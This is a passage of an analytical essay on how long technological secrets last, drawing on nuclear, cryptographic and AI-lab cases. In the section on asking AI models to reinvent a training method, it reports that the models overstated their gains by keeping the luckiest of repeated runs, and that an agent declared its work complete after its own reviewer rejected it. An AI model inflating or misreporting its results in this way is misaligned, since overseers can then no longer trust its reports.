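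Fogbank shows that a nuclear power can lose an important skill within about twenty years, even if it still has the weapons, the laboratories and plenty of money. The Americans did recover the skill, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that this took only some renewed effort and that officials had exaggerated the loss to justify designing new warheads. The group campaigns against such warheads, so it had a reason to play the problem down. Still, a loss that a determined government can reverse in a few years falls far short of uninvention. A country that had dismantled its whole weapons complex would find recovery harder, but we can't tell from Fogbank how much harder.

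The Nth Country Experiment is some evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because three newcomers produced a credible bomb design without training under experienced designers. But they didn't have to build anything, and the problems with Fogbank arose in manufacturing.

### Centrifuges and small teams

The gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, provides stronger counter-evidence. Unlike the Nth Country physicists, centrifuge developers had to build machines that worked. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) uses the history of centrifuge programmes to argue that nearly any state could now make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes his estimate that, by the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able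 to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

Enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, by contrast, had taken more than half of the Manhattan Project's budget. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Oak Ridge had to deliver quickly, using methods nobody had tried at that scale. Even so, a generation later a medium-sized firm could afford industrial capacity that only the richest country could afford in 1943. The time the first nuclear powers took to replicate the technology is therefore a poor guide to how long a later follower would need.

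Kemp's evidence is less damaging to the idea of tacit knowledge than it first appears, because the basic centrifuge reached the West with Gernot Zippe, who had worked on it in the Soviet Union. Wood, Glaser and Kemp recount in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that American intelligence agents intercepted him after his release in 1956. He eventually repeated his Soviet work at the University of Virginia, which led to new centrifuges in the United States and Europe. Collins would have expected the technology to spread through a person in this way. But Zippe's arrival doesn't show that engineers would have failed without him, and later engineers also had published information to work from, as LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* points out.

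The size of a team also doesn't show how long the work will take. Thirty people working for ten years put in the same labour as a hundred working for three, but the difference matters to a state that wants a weapon soon. Kemp's figures are good evidence that a follower can rebuild some tacit knowledge without a large industry or a famous teacher, but turbofan blades show that this isn't true of every technology. LobeLog concludes that governments should rely less on controlling equipment and more on changing what states want.

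### Asking AI models to reinvent a method

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported an experiment that bears much more directly on AI secrets. It gave two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, a strong existing method for improving a language model after its initial training, and asked them to invent a better one. Human researchers had recently published a better method, SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither AI model had seen it. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

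*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. The method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when running times were equal. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods Sol had already learned. The full report of the same title (Owen, 2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, effectively zero.

Both models had reported larger gains because they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. This can make a useless method look good, since the best of ten identical runs will beat the average by about 1.5 standard deviations. Owen and Bye excluded the gains that came from lucky runs.

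SDPO was probably in the newer models' training data, and they did better. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the method, and even searched the code it had been given for SDPO's name. This earned it the highest score, but it still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several experiments went badly. The older Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The design information helped these models but left them much work to do, as it had for the laboratories with papers on the TEA laser.

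Comparing old and new models exaggerates the value of knowing the method, because the newer models were also more capable in general. Giving the paper to Fable 5 was a fairer test, since only its knowledge changed. The experiment also covered just one method, and another might have been much easier to guess or implement.

The 15% and 2% also cannot be compared with Wiener's fifty per cent, which was about a scientist who knows that the problem has an answer. Sol and Fable 5 had a target to beat, which is some encouragement, but less than learning that somebody has already beaten it and by how much. The experiment compares having a method with not having it, and knowing that a solution exists lies somewhere in between.

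Telling an AI model that an answer exists might help mainly by keeping it from stopping too soon. R&D World describes a related study in which AI agents tackled the central questions of research papers that were not yet public. The agents were bad at backing out of dead ends. Two of them spent less than half of their $3,000 budgets, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected the work again. An agent told that an answer existed would have had a better reason to use the remaining time, though it might have spent the money on the same dead end.

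Results like these can go out of date within months. *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026) tested how efficiently models choose experiments and learn from them, with a separate AI agent writing the code. On eight research tasks, the best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. This measure of efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. These results suggest that a repeat of the Epoch AI experiment with newer models could turn out quite differently. They don't contradict Epoch AI's finding that models struggled to carry out even a method they knew, because the test supplied the research problem and left most of the implementation to the separate agent.

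A repeat could also include a comparison that Livermore could not make in 1964, because every capable physicist had heard of Hiroshima. An experimenter can give copies of the same AI model different information. One copy would receive only the task, another would also learn that somebody had succeeded and by how much, and a third would get the paper. The difference between the first two copies' results would measure how much the news alone helps, at least for an AI model.

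## Secret algorithms in cryptography

A new method in cryptography may need only someone who has the right idea, whereas an atomic bomb needs reactors and a jet engine needs a foundry. The histories of two such secrets are well dated because outsiders later published the same ideas and the original inventors then came forward.

### Public keys at GCHQ

In ordinary encryption, the sender and receiver must share a secret key, which somebody has to deliver without an enemy seeing it. Public-key cryptography avoids this by giving the receiver two related keys, a public one that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private one that decrypts it.

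James Ellis thought of secure communication without a shared secret while working at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In the 1960s the armed forces struggled to manage the enormous number of keys they needed. As Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, everyone, including him, thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret, so nobody had a reason to look for an alternative. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report that described a way to protect phone calls. The person receiving the call added noise to the line and later subtracted it, while an eavesdropper heard only the noise. The system was impractical, but it needed no shared secret.

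One night in bed, Ellis proved within minutes that written messages could work the same way. His proof used three tables that anyone could see. The receiver picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender uses that result and the second table to encrypt the message. The receiver decrypts it using the third table and the original random number, which an eavesdropper doesn't have. Ellis circulated the proof inside GCHQ in January 1970. It showed only that the method was possible in principle, because the tables would be impossibly large. His colleagues took almost four years to find a practical version, and he worried that they might be "trying to break some subtle law of mathematics".

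Clifford Cocks found a method of public-key encryption in November 1973. In a toy version, the receiver picks the prime numbers 5 and 7 and publishes their product, 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 18. Anyone who knows the two primes can calculate the exponent needed to decrypt the message, which is 11. Raising 18 to the 11th power and dividing by 35 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. With very large primes, an eavesdropper would have great difficulty finding them from their product. The design is short enough that a spy could have memorised it.

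Malcolm Williamson found a second scheme in January 1974. He later thought of a simpler one, which he wrote up in August 1976. It lets two people agree on a secret key by exchanging numbers publicly.

Academics were reaching the same results by then. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested in June 1976 that public-key cryptography was possible, and that November they published a key exchange almost identical to Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman circulated RSA in April 1977 and published it in a journal in February 1978. Cocks's scheme is a special case of RSA.

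According to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, a US government profile, Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of GCHQ's work at the time. GCHQ released Ellis's history on 1 December 1997, a few days after his death (Schneier, *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, 1998). GCHQ's claim to have been first rests mainly on its own papers, but Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted it.

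In 1977 Hellman and Ralph Merkle presented another kind of public-key scheme that nobody at GCHQ had thought of, though it turned out to be weak.

### An attack that IBM kept quiet

The second secret was a way of breaking ciphers. Around 1974 a team at IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a 64-bit block in 16 rounds, mixing in parts of a secret key and replacing groups of bits using fixed tables called S-boxes.

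Differential cryptanalysis attacks such a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages with a chosen difference between them. Suppose two messages contain the bits 1010 and 1001, which differ in the last two places. Mixing in the key 1100, which flips the first two bits of each, gives 0110 and 0101. These still differ in the last two places, as they would with any key, so an attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key. The S-boxes change the difference, but some changes are more likely than others. With enough pairs, the attacker can use the likely changes to work out parts of the key.

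Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team, reports in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team knew all this by 1974 and chose the S-boxes partly to defeat the attack. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, IBM had concluded that publishing the reasons would reveal the attack. Other countries could then have used it against many ciphers, reducing the American lead in cryptography. Outsiders noticed that IBM was hiding something, but many suspected a deliberate weakness in DES. Coppersmith wrote partly to clear the team of that suspicion, so he had a stake in the story.

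Independent evidence supports him, however. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, published the attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), which reported that it could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The attack was barely practical against all 16 rounds, since the attacker would have to get the target to encrypt more than a thousand terabytes of chosen text. Biham and Shamir also found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker, which would be a strange coincidence if its designers had not known about the attack.

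### Three years and sixteen years

| Idea | Secret version | Public version | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption using a product of primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange in the open | August 1976 (written up) | November 1976 | 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | July 1990 | About 16 years |

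None of the rediscoverers knew that anybody had succeeded, so these lags give a rough baseline for how long an idea stays secret when rivals lack that knowledge and have no spies or captured specimen. The three-month figure is too short, because Williamson had the idea well before he wrote it down. The sixteen-year figure may also be too short, since the NSA could have known of the attack before IBM did.

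The lag was most likely longer because DES, the cipher outsiders studied most, was one that IBM had strengthened against this attack. Someone who tried following differences through DES would have made little progress and might reasonably have given up, much as aircraft designers gave up on stealth when small improvements barely shortened a radar's range.

The breakthrough came from work on weaker ciphers. The Japanese telephone company NTT had proposed a cipher called FEAL, whose first version had only four rounds. Bert den Boer broke it in 1988 using some of the same ideas. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) says that FEAL prompted the first version of their attack. They began work in 1988, and by 1989 Shamir could demonstrate an attack on eight-round DES. The search was therefore quick, and most of the sixteen years passed before anyone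 made a serious start. If IBM had not kept its knowledge secret, FEAL's designers might have built a stronger cipher.

Public-key cryptography had no such obstacle. Once someone questioned the assumption that a shared secret was necessary, the problem was easy to state and a solution was easy to check. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman took five months to find their scheme after Diffie and Hellman published a working key exchange, whereas GCHQ had taken almost four years to find one after Ellis's proof. Diffie and Hellman's paper helped them by describing what to look for, and knowing that a similar practical scheme existed may also have helped.

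Two secrets are far too few to give a typical lag. The lags of 3.4 and 16 years average 9.7 years, but if every secret idea has the same constant chance of rediscovery each year, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 3.5 to 80 years. The three GCHQ lags don't count as three separate cases, because the same people were working on the same problem.

The sample also leaves out any secret that nobody has rediscovered or released. Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir that his team had known about their attack, but he refused to say whether it was the strongest attack the team knew. Still, the two cases show that an idea that needs no factory can stay secret for more than a decade, and that an agency with a head start can lose that lead within a few years without any leak.

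### The announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models in recent months. In a joint statement that both posted (Anthropic 2026), they named no algorithm and said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Rivals therefore know that the weaknesses exist, but not how to find them.

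The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), so outsiders don't have to rely on the companies' word. Neither the companies nor the government have disclosed whether the flaws merely weaken the affected systems or break them completely, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (CyberScoop, 2026).

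The announcement also contains a few hints for rivals. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a rival doesn't need to search for mistakes in particular programs. They don't affect the new American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, which rules out some targets. AI models helped find the weaknesses, which suggests a way to search for them.

Some of this was already public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how one of its models had found a mathematical flaw in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. In October, Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, pointed out that a huge collection of mathematical results released by OpenAI contained no cryptography. In 1942, Flerov had noticed a similar gap in American physics journals. But OpenAI might have found nothing in cryptography worth publishing, and HAWK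 was only a candidate for future use. The December announcement showed that AI models could find flaws in cryptography that people already rely on.

The news may be enough to justify a large search by a rival with strong AI models, as in the four-route example. Ellis and Cocks needed little more than pen and paper, but a rival repeating the 2026 discoveries with AI would need a comparably capable model and the computers to run it. A mathematician might still find the weaknesses without AI.

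Officials also had to decide how much to reveal to get people to replace vulnerable systems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the difficulty of warning the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to the new standards. By the next day, commentators quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) were trying to work out from the NSA's wording what the companies had found.

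### One discovery or two?

Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that neither depended on a unique insight. If so, a third developer with similar models could probably do the same. But the companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. Their searches were also less independent than those of GCHQ and the academics, since AI developers train their models on much of the same published research and test them on the same widely used systems.

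It is also unclear what "separately" means. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites New York Times sources who said that Anthropic had known of one weakness since at least October and that OpenAI replicated it in November. If OpenAI had heard of Anthropic's success, it knew the weakness existed and took perhaps a month or two to replicate the finding. If it hadn't, the two companies made the same discovery independently at nearly the same time. A close competitor seems to have caught up very quickly in either case, but the anonymous accounts don't show which explanation is right.

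Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, the companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The near-simultaneous finds support this argument, though the companies also have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions. As far as the public record shows, differential cryptanalysis is a counterexample, because withholding it seems to have kept it from outsiders for well over a decade. But outsiders in 1974 had not been told there was something to find, and they had no AI models to search for it.

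### How to time this one

We can't count the time rivals take to copy the discoveries from when they were made until the companies reveal those dates. The companies could establish the dates now, without giving anything away, by publishing a cryptographic hash of their unpublished papers, a short fingerprint that anyone could later check against the full text. We can already count from when the news came out, either on 2 December, when the NSA disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting systems in use, or three days later, when the companies gave their own account.

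The clearest evidence that the lag had ended would be a paper by outsiders describing an equivalent attack, followed by confirmation from Anthropic or OpenAI that it matched theirs. Without that confirmation, the outsiders might have found a different weakness, or only part of the same one. They would also need to show that they hadn't used leaked information. A real attack on a vulnerable system would show that somebody else had the method, but not whether they had stolen it.

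Anthropic and OpenAI might instead publish first, perhaps after they move their own systems to the new standards, which they plan to finish in the first half of 2027. The lag would then remain unknown, and we could say only that no public rediscovery had occurred before they published.

Government policy may lengthen the lag too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have paused this research at the Trump administration's request, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping anyone develop cryptographic attacks. A long period without reported weaknesses would therefore be weak evidence that they are hard to find, since some of the developers best able to find them would not be looking.

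A rival intelligence agency that rediscovered the method would have good reason to keep quiet. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, so the method would be valuable to them even after everyone had changed systems. GCHQ kept Cocks's scheme secret for 24 years, including 20 after the public had RSA. The first published rediscovery will therefore give only an upper limit on how long the secret lasted, because someone else may have found it years earlier.

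## Lags between AI developers so far

AI developers have usually matched each other's public models within a few months. Of the rivals in the historical cases, only the engineers who copied the magnetron from a specimen were as quick.

### o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason through a problem at length before answering. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way and performed about as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1's lag at 130 days, counted from o1-preview's release. The lag would be longer if counted from when OpenAI first had the model working in private.

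As with aircraft carriers, the lag depends on what counts as comparable. OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024, and DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score, o1 got 142.8 and the improved R1 got 142.2. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it is reasonable to call the two models level. But if catching up means scoring higher than o1, DeepSeek still hadn't done so after more than five months.

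DeepSeek had public information about o1 and relevant work of its own. OpenAI had said that it trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and anyone could pay to use the model. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it used for R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing to train as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

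Several other developers also produced reasoning models within months of o1. The essay describes a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which one company's breakthrough convinces the others that they can do it too, so they work hard on it. That is close to Wiener's idea, but the news of o1 arrived with a product and a description of the general approach, so we can't tell from this case what the news alone contributed.

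### How Epoch AI times the gap

Most current measurements compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so this roughly compares followers with leaders. The match isn't exact, because Amazon releases open-weight models and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its own closed.

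Epoch AI measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap is the number of days since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the closed model as significantly better only if the open-weight model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of the resamples.

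The average gap was four months. It would be six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright.

The 5% rule shortens the measured gap for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kimi came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored on its release on 18 November 2025. On the strict test, the gap that day was therefore at least five months. If the 5% rule counts Kimi as level with Gemini 3 Pro, the gap starts on 11 December, when GPT-5.2 took the lead, and is a little over four months. The rule favours the follower, especially when scores are noisy.

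The gap averaged 8 points. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take just under seven months, which is closer to the strict figure than to the headline one. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average gap of three months, or about 7 points, so the gap in points may have grown slightly.

Raschka uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and measures the lag on the day a developer releases a model's weights:

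| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

An open-weight model's lag is shortest at release, then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. If a follower releases a model every four months, and each is two months behind at release, its lag grows from two months to six between releases and averages four.

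### Cyber skills and private tests

The gap in cyber skills has been wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Its developer, Z.ai, had held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's abilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

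*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a similar range that summer for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months, so open-weight models seem to have narrowed the gap. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, still judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber work than the strongest closed American models.

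Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer than they are, because developers can train their models to do well on those benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

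Part of that difference may come from how the models are tested. To keep private questions away from Chinese developers, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. A few of the private benchmarks are also not completely private, and the leaks mostly favour closed models.

### Estimates for Chinese developers

Estimates of how far China trailed the United States in 2026 ranged from two to nine months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months. Raschka put the leading Chinese open-weight model about three months behind in early December. In November, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American companies led by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*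 that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

The choice of tests probably explains much of the spread. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 30 on which Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but only 12 on which it beat the stronger Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 could look level with the leaders or clearly behind them, depending on which benchmarks someone picked.

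China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in scores at around 3%. Converting that to months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% lower than the leading closed model when Kimi was three months behind.

### Looking back and looking forward

All these lags measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. Someone guarding a secret wants to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two figures are the same only if both sides improve at the same steady rate.

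Suppose the leader has been gaining 14 points a year and the follower is 8 points behind. The leader was at the follower's present level just under seven months ago. The follower will reach the leader's present level in just under seven months if it also gains 14 points a year, almost ten months if it gains 10, and less than five if it gains 20.

When the leader advances suddenly, rivals take longer to match its newest models, but this doesn't change the measured lag, which is how long they took to match older ones. In April 2026 AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in cyber skill, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its four-to-seven-month range doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps, since GLM-5.2 had matched only earlier models.

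Averaging forward lags has the same problem as averaging the historical ones, because it leaves out leads that no follower has closed yet. Dating each lag by when the follower caught up avoids this bias, but the average then describes leads that have already ended.

### How much technique there is to copy

A short lag might mean that secrets leak quickly, or that the leader's advantage never depended much on secrets. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to find out how much of a model's performance comes from its developer's own techniques. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

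log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. The period effect measures progress that all developers shared. The developer effect measures what one company did consistently better than others, and the remainder is specific to each model. According to the equation, ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which is enough to raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

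The same number converts the other effects into compute. By this measure, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times as efficiently. Models from the same company also varied, with those at the 90th percentile using compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

Among the best models, however, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period, scored 30%, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model of the last, scored 85% and used about 5,000 times as much compute. The log-odds rose by 2.5. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which subtracted 1.3. The company difference had the same effect as using only about 2.4 times as much compute.

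Technique mattered much more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score a modest 15% fell by a factor of 50, and companies' own techniques contributed about as much to that drop as shared progress did.

These results suggest that a rival with all of a leader's methods but a tenth of its compute would still fall well short of the leader's best model. The methods could still help it a great deal if it only wanted a good, cheap model. The Soviet Union was in a similar position when it had a bomb design but was still waiting for plutonium.

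The study may understate how much secrets have mattered at the frontier. If every rival copies a secret within a few months, the equation counts it as shared progress. If a company discovers something halfway through the period, part of the benefit is counted in the remainder. The estimates for the leading companies are also weak. OpenAI's developer effect is equivalent to about ten times as much compute, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true advantage could be zero. Mertens and colleagues had to use an outsider's guesses for the compute behind many closed models, although leaving those models out didn't change the main result.

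They also excluded reasoning models, including o1, the best recent example of a new technique that advanced the frontier, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. When they added ten reasoning models as a check, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

### Why these are not copying times

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with a lag of 64 days, but Moonshot must have started much of its work before Anthropic released that model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* assumes that a training run takes about three months, so a follower that learned all of a leader's methods on release day would still need that long. The lag therefore doesn't mean that Moonshot copied anything in 64 days. Moonshot resembled Mansfield's early starter, who begins while the leader is still developing the product.

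Z.ai has an even longer history. The company dates from 2019, and its GLM line began with a model that a Tsinghua University research group released in March 2021. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's strong results is that the company is very good at what it does. Newcomers have also been quick, but they were trying to match models they could download and study. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that many Chinese companies took only six months to get close to the best open-weight models, and that some had started only after DeepSeek's success.

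Followers can also learn from a closed model by buying access to it. In distillation, a developer collects a rival model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them. The developer's model gains some of the rival model's abilities without the developer learning how the rival produced them. By contrast, Soviet engineers who had a Rolls-Royce engine still had to learn how to make the blades.

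In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but calls the evidence patchy. Distilling R1 into another model takes only about 4 billion tokens, or word fragments. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that American government agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts in the article say this isn't the only reason for China's progress.

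Distillation works less well when the student model is small. R1 scored 80% on a set of competition mathematics problems. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 73%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Followers probably have to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves to build models that reason well across many kinds of task. They also can't distil a model that the leader never releases.

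Methods also spread through hiring and published papers. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, a French developer with much less compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Leading developers benefit too, because they hire from their rivals and read what DeepSeek publishes.

All of this makes the lags shorter than they would be for a well-kept secret, though a shortage of compute makes them longer. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so a follower may know what to do but not yet have the chips to do it.

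The measurements also leave out unreleased models. In a forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 at less than two months, although they were released 74 days apart. Another replied that the true gap was about six months, simply because Anthropic already had the stronger Mythos model when it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Both were guessing, but the second was right that a lag counted from public releases misses part of the lead. None of these figures include the unreleased models behind the cryptography discoveries of December 2026.

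### If the leader slowed down

Some people want American companies to slow the development of the most advanced AI, to leave more time for safety work. On 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the current lag of Chinese models is a poor guide to whether the United States could do this without losing too much ground. They argued that the useful figure is the gap that would remain after a slowdown.

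They divide Chinese AI capabilities into two parts. One rests on China's own chips, researchers and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in Chinese research. They pay particular attention to distillation, because it plausibly matters a great deal and American companies could do something about it.

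Whether and how fast China closes a given lag depends on how much of its progress relies on American progress. As a rough calculation, suppose both sides improve by 14 points a year, China is 8 points behind, and the United States then slows to 4 points a year. If China's progress is entirely home-grown, China keeps improving by 14 points a year and catches up in under ten months. If half of its progress relies on American progress and slows in proportion, China improves by 9 points a year and catches up in about 19 months. If all of its progress relies on American progress, China also slows to 4 points a year and never catches up.

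Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives another reason to think the lag matters less than it seems. In Parrack's view, the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a few months' lead in research. With more compute, the United States can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so it could keep much of its advantage while slowing down, provided export controls continue to work.

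Nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on American models, but a crackdown on distillation may provide some evidence. Ahmed lists it among the pressures on Chinese developers in late 2026. If their lag now grows, distillation was probably helping to keep it short. But export controls on chips also constrain these companies, so it will be hard to tell how much each contributed to any increase.

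## How far analysts carry these cases over to AI secrets

Lags between released AI models are weak evidence of how long a company can keep an unpublished technique secret. Analysts forecasting this have had to reason from older technologies, and they disagree about which lessons still apply.

### Brow's three technologies

In 2014 the Pentagon launched a search for new military technology, with early cost estimates of $18 billion or more over five years. Brow wrote his thesis to find out how long an advantage gained this way might last. He compared early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth on four variables: the political context, each side's scientific and industrial resources, the leader's security, and "systemic integration", his term for how well a country built the technology into its strategy and organisation.

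| Technology | Leader | Length of the advantage | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning radar | Britain | About nine months in 1940 | Germany turned its own radars into an effective air-defence system |
| Atomic bomb | United States | Under five years | The first Soviet test |
| Stealth aircraft | United States | Mid-1980s to 2002 | Chinese and Russian defences that keep American forces at a distance |

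Only the atomic figure measures how long a rival took to copy the technology, since the other two advantages ended without being copied. The 2002 date is also less reliable than it looks, because Brow takes it from the year an American think tank published its first papers on such defences, which isn't necessarily when the defences became a serious problem.

Brow concluded that integration into strategy and an unstable political context mattered most, and he treated industrial strength as a precondition. His answer to how long an advantage lasts was "it depends", and he thought secrecy could extend it only slightly.

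Three cases can't support a ranking of four variables, because too many rankings fit them equally well. Integration seemed decisive for radar and stealth but, by Brow's account, not for the bomb. His low ranking of secrecy also conflicts with his evidence, since he thinks spies considerably shortened the Soviet work on the bomb and strict secrecy guaranteed the American lead in stealth until 1991. He chose stealth mainly because its advantage had lasted so long, so that case can't show how long such advantages usually last.

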